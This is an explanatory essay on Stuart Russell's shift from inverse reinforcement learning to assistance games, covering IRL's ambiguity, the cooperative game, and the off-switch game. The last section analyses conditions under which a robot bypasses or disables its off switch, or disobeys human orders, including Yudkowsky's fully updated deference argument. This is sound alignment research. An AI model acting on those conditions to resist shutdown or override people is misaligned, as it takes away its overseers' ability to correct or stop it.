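# Stuart Russell's move from inverse reinforcement learning to assistance games

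## Inverse reinforcement learning and why Russell gave it a new purpose

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In 1998 he posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is to work out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching it act. In 2016 he and three Berkeley colleagues described a game between a person and a robot in which the robot works for the person without fully knowing what the person wants. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Russell now calls it an assistance game.

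Assistance games carry over the mathematics of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) but have a different purpose. IRL began as a way to model behaviour and copy skills, while assistance games are a proposal for keeping capable machines useful to people and under their control. Around 2014, Russell changed his account of IRL's purpose.

### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Suppose a cat is always either in the kitchen or on the sofa, and can stay or move. A researcher can model it as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the possible states (kitchen, sofa), the possible actions (stay, move), the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action according to how good it is for the cat. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the cat got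 there. Most MDPs also include a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, such as "Go to the sofa, and once there stay put." Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time, and the designer usually has to supply the reward.

IRL does the reverse, inferring rewards from behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem as follows. The learner has the MDP without its reward function, plus either the observed agent's policy or some recorded stretches of its behaviour, and must find the reward function that best explains what the agent did. In the cat example, the learner sees that the cat always heads for the sofa and must work out which rewards would make that the right thing to do.

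Control engineers had asked a similar question long before. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Rudolf Kalman posed the "inverse optimal control" problem in 1964 and solved a simple case of it, and the first MDP version came in a paper that Russell wrote with Andrew Ng in 2000.

### The original reasons

Russell presented the three-page *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) at a conference on computational learning theory. Arora and Doshi report that he had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. A foraging bee, for instance, trades nectar against flying distance and danger, but nobody can directly observe how much weight it gives each. IRL offered a way to estimate those weights from where the bee flies.

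Arora and Doshi also credit Russell with an argument about transfer. A policy specifies what to do in each state, so it may stop working if the environment changes slightly. The reward function still applies because it describes what the agent is trying to achieve, and a learner can use it to work out a new policy.

Ng and Russell gave two uses for the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). One was again scientific, to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. The other was a practical use they called apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill by watching someone who already has it. To write a reward function for good driving, a designer would have to list everything that matters and then decide, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) points out, exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Recording a competent driver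 is easier. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, makes the same point to his students by asking what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle.

Safety is not among these reasons. Ng and Russell's abstract does not mention it, and Arora and Doshi do not list it among the motives for the 1998 paper. Researchers in this early literature did recognize that a good reward function is hard to write, but they treated this as a nuisance for engineers, who faced more trial and error if they chose badly, and not as a danger to the public.

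### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Ng and Russell's main theoretical result says exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. Label the actions so that the observed agent takes action a₁ in every state. Its policy is then optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P with an action as its subscript is a table that gives, for each state, the chances of landing in each state after that action. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The inverse in the middle, multiplied by R, gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent will collect from there onward if it keeps to its policy. The bracket on the left compares the action the agent takes with the one it passes up. So the condition requires that a single departure from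 the policy never puts the agent somewhere of higher value. The reward for the current state does not affect the comparison because the agent receives it whichever action it picks, as Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test. If R is all zeros, every value is zero, so the left side is zero, which satisfies "at least zero". An agent with this reward has no reason to prefer one action to another, so whatever it does is optimal. The same is true of any reward that is equal in all states.

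Even without these empty cases, many reward functions can fit the same behavior, as the cat example shows. In this example, the kitchen is A, the sofa is B, and the cat goes to B from wherever it is and stays there.

- The value of B is R(B) collected for ever, which comes to R(B)/(1 − γ).
- The value of A is one helping of R(A) and then the sofa for ever, or R(A) + γR(B)/(1 − γ).
- Subtract the value of A from the value of B, and what remains is R(B) − R(A).

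The condition therefore reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the sofa satisfy it. So do rewards of 0 and 100, or −2 and −1, where the cat dislikes both places but dislikes the kitchen more. Watching for longer does not help to tell these rewards apart, since a cat with any of them would always behave the same way.

The differences begin to matter when the cats' surroundings change. If a door opens to a garden worth 0, the cat that gets 1 from the sofa stays where it is, while the miserable cat leaves at once. An observer who had inferred the wrong reward function would have explained every past movement but would still predict the next one incorrectly. This somewhat weakens the argument about transfer. A reward function does carry over to new surroundings better than a policy if it is the right one, but behaviour in the old surroundings may not reveal which one is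 right.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it by adding a preference among the candidates. Of all the rewards that satisfy the condition, their method picks one that maximises the total margin, summed over the states, by which the observed action beats the next-best action. The method caps the size of each reward, since otherwise it could widen the margin without limit by scaling up all the rewards. It also subtracts a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards, which favours simple answers in which most states have a reward of zero. Each part is linear in the rewards, or can be rewritten to be, so the problem is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

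With rewards capped between −1 and 1 and no penalty, the program applied to the cat returns 1 for the sofa and −1 for the kitchen. The cat has done nothing to show that it dislikes the kitchen. The −1 comes from the rule about margins. If the penalty is high enough, both numbers drop to zero, even though the cat's behaviour hasn't changed. Ng and Russell openly described their selection rules as heuristics.

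They also considered the more realistic case where the observer has only samples of behaviour. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed, and the learner must find the weights. It starts with a random policy and chooses weights under which the expert does better than that policy. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the policies the expert must outperform, and repeats.

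The test problems were small. One was a five-by-five grid with a reward in one square, and the estimated reward became simpler as the penalty rose. The others were a continuous version of the grid and the "mountain car", a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The experimenters had set the true reward in each problem, so they could check the estimate against it, which isn't possible with a bee or a person.

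Within a few years, IRL had practical uses. Arora and Doshi describe a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres after IRL had estimated an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features, and later systems that predicted taxi drivers' routes. Ambiguity about the true preferences did little harm in such cases, because if the helicopter flies the manoeuvre well, it hardly matters whether the estimated preferences match the pilot's. Arora and Doshi recommend a measure of error based on this idea. It compares how well the learned policy and the expert's policy score on the true reward, so it can be zero even when the two policies differ.

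The condition above makes a more troublesome assumption, that the observed agent acts optimally. People do not, and Ng and Russell listed this among the problems for later work.

### The Metro and the written record

Russell had thought about badly chosen objectives well before 2014. The third edition of his textbook (2009) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The book also discusses the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. By February 2014 he was on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed him about the risks of super-intelligent systems (Coefficient Giving, *Stuart Russell, Professor of Computer Science and Smith-Zadeh Professor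 in Engineering*, 2014).

The best-known account of his change of mind is a more dramatic one, told by Maggie Jackson in a Skeptic essay adapted from her 2023 book on uncertainty. One winter evening in 2014, Russell, on sabbatical in Paris, was riding the Metro to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, which he was about to practise. It struck him that "the aggregate quality of human experience" was what mattered, and that improving it was therefore the purpose of AI. A machine cannot know in advance what would improve that experience, so it would have to be uncertain about its objective and keep learning. In a 2022 interview, he told Jackson that a key part of the idea was that the uncertainty is permanent. He gives much the same account of the music and the purpose of AI in Gulf News' *Will AI rule the world?*, where he places the episode nearly ten years earlier.

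Both accounts are recollections, and their chronology is imprecise. "Winter 2014" could mean January or December, so the Metro ride may have come before or after the GiveWell interview. Russell's publications from that period are a better guide to what he thought then.

In November 2014 the website Edge published Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*, an essay that dismissed talk of AI as an existential threat, and invited replies. Russell's reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", argued that the danger comes from competent decision-making, not from consciousness or malice. The utility function a designer gives a machine, which measures how good each outcome is, may not match what people value. A capable machine will also tend to protect itself and gather resources, whatever its task, because doing so helps it succeed. Russell added a familiar point from optimisation, that if the objective depends on only some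 of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a machine told only to minimise journey time has no reason to spare the passengers or the people on the road.

His remedy was to change the field's goal from intelligence as such to intelligence "provably aligned with human values", a call that CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* highlighted in its summary. The reply also uses the phrase "value alignment problem", one of his earliest dated uses of the term and perhaps the first. He now prefers "preferences" to "values", for reasons he gives in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*. The reply does not mention IRL or propose that the machine should be uncertain about its objective.

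Both ideas appear in a short essay he wrote for Edge in 2015, the same year he published a list of research priorities for beneficial AI with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. He complained that AI had followed economics and operations research in treating the utility function as given from outside, so that if the function was wrong, the AI system was not at fault. He offered IRL as "one possibility" for doing better. For example, a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns something about when coffee is desirable. He added that the robot should not come to want coffee itself, and this caution became one of the 2016 paper's two objections to plain IRL. The other was that people teach poorly if they act as though nobody were learning from them.

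The essay also contains a first version of the uncertain machine. A risk-averse system that starts with very broad assumptions about what people might value should consult them at length before it does anything serious. Russell's undated slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, which cite an article from 2014, set out the same plan under the heading "Value alignment". They include an item called "Cooperative IRL", defined as a reward function for several agents whose equilibria work out best for humans, which is only a sketch of the later game.

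The claim that the uncertainty never ends is missing from the reply, the essay and the slides. In the essay, the machine investigates first and acts afterwards, and nothing rules out its finishing the investigation. Russell may well have had the stronger idea on the Metro and left it out of a short piece for general readers. Alternatively, eight years of work on the subject may have led him to remember the idea he had that evening as stronger than it was. The texts of 2014 and 2015 fit either explanation, so the Metro story is weak evidence of when he first thought of the uncertainty as permanent.

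### An old tool and a discarded assumption

Russell kept his earlier claims about IRL when he gave it a new purpose. The 1998 and 2000 papers and the 2015 essay all treat it as a way to learn an agent's goals. The new use was an obvious one, because IRL infers unstated goals and the worry was now that people cannot state theirs.

Russell's own textbook had taught a generation of students that the designer supplies the objective and the field's job is to maximise it. He abandoned that assumption, which IRL had left in place. In the apprenticeship version, the machine infers a reward function from the expert and then optimises it just as it would one written by hand. Russell had known for years that a reward written by hand could go wrong, as the vacuum cleaner example shows. Around 2014 he came to believe that the fault lay in the definition of AI, and that better programming of individual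 rewards would not fix it.

The new purpose is also far more demanding. A biologist who infers the wrong reward for a bee only ends up with a poor model of the bee, but a capable machine that infers the wrong reward for its owner will act on it, possibly in circumstances that the owner's past behaviour never covered. This is the same problem as in the example of the cat and the garden, with much more at stake. The owner also does not act optimally, unlike the expert in Ng and Russell's condition. Russell conceded in the 2015 essay that people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed" and that he did not expect the problem to be easy. He was optimistic mostly for practical reasons. There is an enormous record of human behaviour and of people's attitudes to it, and there is a commercial incentive to solve the problem, since nobody will buy a household robot that misjudges what its owners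 care about. Neither of these removes the ambiguity that he and Ng had identified in 2000. More data of the same kind does not reduce it, so a machine would have to do something other than observe people to narrow it.

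## The 2016 game between a human and a robot

Dylan Hadfield-Menell was starting the second year of his doctorate at Berkeley when his adviser, presumably Russell back from Paris, returned from a year's sabbatical and suggested that they change their research direction entirely, to AI safety. Hadfield-Menell told this story on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019). They first had to define the problem precisely. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) offered a formal definition of value alignment, and began with two reasons why plain IRL falls short of it.

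Russell cautioned in his 2015 essay that the robot should not want coffee for itself. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches someone's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink the coffee. To avoid this, the designer fixes the robot's objective from the start as reward for the human, and the robot gets better at pursuing it as it learns the human's reward function.

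The other, more fundamental flaw is that IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching and does the task as well as possible. But someone who makes coffee efficiently never opens the cupboard where the spare coffee is, and never shows what to do if the pot has stayed too long on the hot plate. A person who wanted the robot to learn would do both, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol is for. Standard IRL doesn't allow for this kind of teaching or for questions. It even rules out telling the robot what you want, as Hadfield-Menell pointed out on AXRP, because a plain IRL system would treat speech only as a demonstration of how to talk.

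Teaching can also help resolve the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found in 2000. A person who knows that the robot is learning can deliberately choose actions that distinguish between two candidate rewards.

### The parts of the game

The game adds a second player and a secret to an ordinary MDP. It consists of:

- a set of world states S, which both players can see;
- a set of actions for the human, Aᴴ, and another for the robot, Aᴿ;
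- a transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which gives the chance of each next state after both have acted;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, encodes what this human wants;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which is the same for both players;
- a prior P₀, the probabilities of each starting state and each θ before play begins;
- a discount factor γ.

The game starts with a random draw of the starting state and θ from the prior, P₀. Only the human sees θ, though both players know P₀. At each step, both see the state, choose actions and see what the other did. They earn the same reward, but the robot never sees it, and its policy can depend only on past states and actions.

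The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the definition requires neither, because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both of them. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) gives the human's incentive to behave informatively as the reason for the word "cooperative" in the game's name. In a 2014 model by Fern and colleagues, a helper also had to work out a person's hidden goal, but the model treated the person as part of the environment, so the person could not choose to help.

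Economists study a similar arrangement, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer must find incentives for an employee whose interests differ from the employer's. The robot in the game has no interests of its own, so all of its misalignment comes from not knowing θ. This is a large simplification, because it assumes that somebody has already built a machine whose only aim is to maximize the human's reward.

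### Turning two players into one

The human and the robot do best by following the pair of policies that earns the most expected reward. Finding such a pair is extremely hard for cooperating agents in general. Each agent may have seen things the other has not and must reason about what the other has seen, and these private histories grow with every step. General algorithms take doubly exponential time.

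In this game the only private information is θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore borrow a construction in which an imaginary coordinator sees everything that both players can see and gives each of them instructions. The robot gets a plain action. The human gets a rule, such as "make tea if θ favours tea, otherwise make coffee", since the coordinator does not know θ either. The coordinator is a single agent in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP with part of the state hidden. According to the paper's first theorem, the number of hidden states in this POMDP is

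$$|S_C| = |S| \cdot |\Theta|.$$

With 100 world states and 10 candidate rewards there are 1,000 hidden states, however long the game lasts.

An agent in a POMDP can act optimally if it keeps track of how probable each hidden state is, and it can forget how it arrived at those probabilities. Here the world state is in plain view, so all that remains to track is the robot's belief about θ. Call that belief b. When the human takes action aᴴ in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

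$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, \theta).$$

The last factor is the probability that a human with preferences θ would have taken the action this human just took. To compute it, the robot needs a human model, which is an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. The theorem assumes that this model is correct.

The reduced problem is still large. If the human has five actions and θ has ten possible values, the human could follow any of 5¹⁰ rules, nearly ten million, and the coordinator must choose among them at every step. Later algorithms reduced the computation this requires.

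### Paperclips and staples

To show that teaching can be worthwhile, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the game into a learning phase, in which the human demonstrates, and a deployment phase, in which the robot works alone. In their example each phase lasts one move. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

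The robot has nothing more to learn by the time it moves. The paper's second theorem states that it should then act as if θ equaled the mean of its belief. If that mean is m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 90 paperclips are worth 90m, and the mixed batch is worth 50 whatever m is. So the robot should make the mixed batch when m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

Suppose that θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. In an expert demonstration, the human ignores the robot and makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects expert demonstrations concludes only that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It therefore makes 90 staples, worth 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, they are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less than two staples. But an expert would make one of each only at θ = 0.5, so the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51.

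The same comparison shows when the sacrifice is worth making. For θ below 0.5:

- two staples followed by 90 more earn 92(1 − θ);
- one of each followed by 50 of each earns 51;
- the mixed demonstration wins when 92(1 − θ) < 51, which means θ > 41/92, or about 0.446.

Swapping paperclips and staples gives the upper limit, 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these limits, the human should make one of each. A robot that knows this can no longer conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, but the interval is centred on 0.5, so it still makes 50 of each. Neither player can then do better by changing only their own policy, so the two policies form an equilibrium.

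This example proves the third theorem, that in some games an expert demonstration is not the best reply to a robot that expects one. In this game, teaching is only slightly better. Averaged over all values of θ, expert demonstrations earn 92 × 0.75 = 69, and teaching earns 25/92 more, or about 69.27, a gain of 0.4 per cent. Even if the robot knew θ from the start, the average would be only about 69.28.

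### A simulated teacher on a grid

In the 2016 paper's experiment, a simulated human spent half of the available time teaching a robot by steering it around a grid. The robot then started again from a random square and had to collect as much reward as it could on its own. The reward depended on 3 or 10 features, each a smooth bump around a point that both players knew. The human's θ gave each feature a weight between −1 and 1. The robot inferred the weights with a standard method, maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that people usually choose good paths but sometimes make mistakes.

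One simulated human gave expert demonstrations and the other taught. The teacher chose the path τ that maximised

$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, so the first term is the reward the path collects. φ_θ is the totals that the robot would expect to see from someone with preferences θ, and the second term penalises paths that differ from them. The number η sets how much reward the teacher will give up for clarity. In one example the expert went straight to the best region and stayed there, and the robot learned where the best region was but little else. The teacher visited both of the good regions, and the robot came away with a much better picture of the whole grid.

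Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both humans on 500 randomly drawn reward functions. They measured how much reward the robot lost through its errors, how far its predicted paths were from the right ones, and how far its estimated rewards were from the true ones. Teaching beat expert demonstration on all three measures, with F statistics above 962, which practically rule out chance but do not show how large the benefit was.

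A follow-up varied how rational the robot expected its teacher to be, and the robot did best with an intermediate setting. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration, and if it expected perfection, too many different rewards predicted the same path.

Unlike real teachers, the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, so a later experiment with real people is more persuasive. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), participants chose ingredients while a robot tried to work out which recipe they had in mind. They completed the task more successfully with a robot that expected them to teach than with one that used plain IRL, and most preferred working with it. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One said she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.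 People seem to teach without being told to, at least in a small task where they know exactly what they want.

### Shared codes and uncertain humans

The optimal pair of policies is the best the players can do if they "coordinate perfectly" before the human sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this is infeasible in practice because nobody can program the human.

In the office-supplies game, the players could agree on a reversed code, in which two paperclips mean "make staples". The human loses a little reward on her own move by using this code, but once both players expect it, neither gains by abandoning it alone, so it is also an equilibrium. If a human who cares only about staples uses the reversed code with a robot that reads demonstrations in the ordinary way, the robot makes her 90 paperclips.

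Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that, in general, an agreed code can carry almost unlimited information about what a person wants, but the robot may do arbitrarily badly if the two sides hold even slightly different versions of the code. Imitating what people do carries less information but is much more robust, because it relies only on people doing roughly what they want. A designer has to trade information against robustness, and the theorem about optimal pairs does not help with this because it assumes the two sides have already agreed on a code.

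The human in the game also knows θ, and θ never changes. Hadfield-Menell has called these deliberate simplifications. Russell was already careful about the first in early 2017, when he put the word "knows" in quotation marks in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*. He later gave the example of the durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. He has never tried it, so he does not know whether he likes it. A follow-up model by Lawrence Chan, Hadfield-Menell and others, the assistive multi-armed bandit, drops the assumption that the human knows θ. In that model the person learns what she likes by trying things, so the robot should not infer much from her first choice between tea and coffee if she has never tasted either.

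Another weak point is Θ, the set of candidate rewards. Bayesian updating can correct a prior that gives the true reward the wrong probability, but not if the prior excludes that reward entirely. Hadfield-Menell's example on AXRP was Facebook, which measured how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it. A learner will never infer that regret matters if none of its candidate rewards include a term for it.

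### Preferences and irrationality

Lee Sedol lost a Go match to the program AlphaGo in 2016. A robot that assumed he was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose, since he played losing moves. Russell uses this example to explain why a machine needs a realistic model of human limitations. One might hope that the machine could learn both this model and the person's preferences from behaviour.

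Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Even if the observer knows this policy perfectly, and so can predict everything the person will do, every reward function remains possible, because for each one some planner turns it into the observed behaviour.

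The cat that always goes to the sofa may like the sofa and plan well, hate it and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and head for sofas regardless. The garden door from the earlier example would not distinguish these explanations, because the bad planner would get that choice backwards too. This problem is worse than the ambiguity described in 2000, some of which an observer could remove by watching a rational agent in enough different surroundings.

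Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and find that this preference does not help. Any pair that explains a person's behaviour contains enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. An absurd pair, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and a planner that picks the action with the largest immediate reward, takes only a few more lines of code than the behaviour, so it is close to the minimum. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so a person's true preferences and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

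Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must record the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, but the result about reversed preferences does not depend on it and is a serious problem by itself. To choose between the pairs, the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are claims about what people value or how they reason that observation cannot supply.

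Russell replied in a Future of Life Institute interview about his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He said the chess champion Garry Kasparov could logically have wanted to lose every game and been so confused that he kept playing the best moves, but the word "preference" would then lose its meaning. If someone is offered a lump of coal or a $1,000 bill and takes the money, it would be daft to insist that they wanted the coal. Russell proposed assuming minimal rationality, meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one, and working outwards from there to the harder cases. He also counts speech as behaviour, along with everything people have ever written, filmed or broadcast.

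That is a good answer in practice, but it does not refute the theorem, because minimal rationality is itself a normative assumption. Speech does not avoid the problem either, because it is also behavior, and a Kasparov with everything reversed would still say that he wanted to win. Testimony helps only if the machine assumes that people mostly mean what they say. Russell thought that he and Armstrong differed mainly in emphasis, and this seems right. People work out one another's wishes every day and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share the necessary assumptions, and designers can try to build those assumptions into machines.

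The theorem rules out a machine that learns its model of humans without any starting assumptions, and it means that more data will not necessarily expose an error in the part of the model the designers supplied. Rohin Shah, another Berkeley researcher, described a middle course on AXRP (2020), in which the machine learns a "planning module" alongside the reward instead of relying on a fixed list of biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising. That attempt starts from a planner that is close to rational, so it also depends on an assumption from outside the data.

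### Three principles and a new name

Russell described the game for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). According to 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he proposed three principles for designing AI systems. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is "initially uncertain" about what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. These principles correspond to the game's shared reward, the hidden θ and the human's visible actions.

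The first principle makes some familiar rules unnecessary, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence. Russell's machine would protect itself only so far as that served people. He credits the second principle with the safety benefits, and it underlies the argument that such a machine will let people switch it off. The third principle still faces the problem of modelling humans. Russell told 80,000 Hours that what people do and what they prefer are different things, and gave damage to the climate as an example. A machine that learns from behaviour must somehow distinguish the two. He also said that the principles alone do not guarantee safety. The mathematics treats the machine's program as separate from the world it acts on, but a real machine could ask someone to rewire it.

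The word "initially" in the second principle leaves open whether the uncertainty ever ends. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ended their 2016 paper by hoping for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose", which suggests that the uncertainty does end. By October 2019 Russell was saying that nobody could ever build the right objective into a machine, partly because people do not fully know their own preferences. This is a better reason for permanent uncertainty than any in the game, because there the human knows θ and a robot with a good enough teacher could learn all of it.

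The name changed at about the same time. Russell (2019) still used "Cooperative IRL" in slides from February, but in the book, published that October, he calls the approach an assistance game. The new term is broader and no longer suggests that the main task is to infer a reward from a demonstration. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described the 2016 game as the simplest case of an assistance game and said the wider class can include people who are still finding out what they want.

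## Whether an uncertain machine lets itself be switched off

Russell had warned in 2014 that a capable machine has a reason to protect itself, and he later summed this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason, and proved that it does in one very simple case. This is the main safety argument for assistance games, and most later work is about how far it extends beyond that case.

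In the talk slides *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell explains that adjusting the reward for being off does not solve the problem. If the robot gets less reward for being off than for carrying on, it will resist being switched off, and if it gets more, it will switch itself off at once and do no work. The designer wants a robot that carries on by default and stops when a person decides it should, and no fixed reward produces both.

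### The game and the proof

The robot is considering a single action, which is worth U to the human. U can be negative. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Both players receive the same payoff, as in any assistance game. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing the switch, for a payoff of U;
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
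- announce the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it (U) or presses the switch (0).

A rational human allows the action if U is at least zero and otherwise presses the switch. Waiting therefore pays whichever is larger, U or 0. For every possible U, that amount is at least U and also at least 0, so its average is at least as large as the average of either:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],0).$$

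The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking. So deferring to a rational human is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, which yields 8 on average. The extra 4 is the expected loss that the human prevents.

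The argument depends on the human having a reason for pressing the switch. If lightning triggered the switch half the time, waiting would yield 2, and the robot would do better to act.

### Human error and the robot's confidence

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields 8(1 − e) from good actions and loses 4e on bad ones, for a total of 8 − 12e. This exceeds the 4 from acting without waiting only if e is below 1/3.

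A more confident robot tolerates much less human error. If it is 99% sure the action is good, acting yields 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9 − 10.1e, so waiting is better only if e is below about 2%. As the robot approaches certainty, this limit falls to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of U has a reason to bypass the switch unless the human is perfectly rational, and even then it gains nothing by waiting.

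They also worked out the case where the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\dot\pi^H] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

The term with the dot measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises as U rises, which roughly indicates how good the human's judgement is. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgement favour waiting, while a strong opinion held by the robot weighs against it.

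A robot should sometimes not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. Designers also can't rely on making every robot extremely uncertain for safety, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants defers more but is less useful to its owner. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

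In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) drops the assumption that the robot can read the human's preferences perfectly. For example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking yields 40 on average, while asking yields 40.5 if her answer is always reliable. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob should book without asking. For any error rate above zero, Rob stops deferring if it is confident enough that the booking is good for Alice.

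Neth also separates deferring from learning, which the 2016 paper had treated as much alike. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and still make the decision himself, hearing it would never hurt. But at an error rate of 2%, he would book the hotel whatever she said. A machine can therefore have an incentive to listen to people without having one to obey them.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) had already studied a human who gives a series of imperfect orders. It proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. Otherwise the robot can do better by working out what she wants and sometimes disobeying. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were right. Russell was a co-author, so he was not promising a machine that always obeys.

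### Fully updated deference

The robot that is 80% sure could later become 99% sure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bases an objection on this point in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. He argues that once a machine has learned everything it can about its objective, it has no further reason to defer. If it can predict this, it also has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

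In the Arbital example, a machine gives each of three utility functions a 1/3 probability of being the right one. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button and concludes that the first is wrong. It could now pursue a compromise between the other two, or it could shut down and leave the work to the humans, who know which one is right. Shutting down can be the better choice even if the humans are less capable than the machine, because they will pursue the right one, while the compromise may serve neither well. But the machine could also avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows what they know, and then pursue the right one itself.

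Suppose the robot in the earlier example can find out for itself whether the action is good, but doing so lowers its payoff by c. Its expected payoff is then 8 − c, compared with 8 − 12e if it defers. If the human errs 5% of the time, deferring yields 7.4, so the robot does better to disable the switch and investigate if c is less than 0.6. Even if the human never errs, the robot may do better to disable the switch when shutdown would also rule out useful work later. If the robot could find another action worth 5 whenever the first turned out to be bad, staying on would yield 9 − c, while deferring would still yield 8.

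Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded much of this in 2016. In their model, the human's decision was the robot's only source of information, which they called an important limitation. They wrote that with other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

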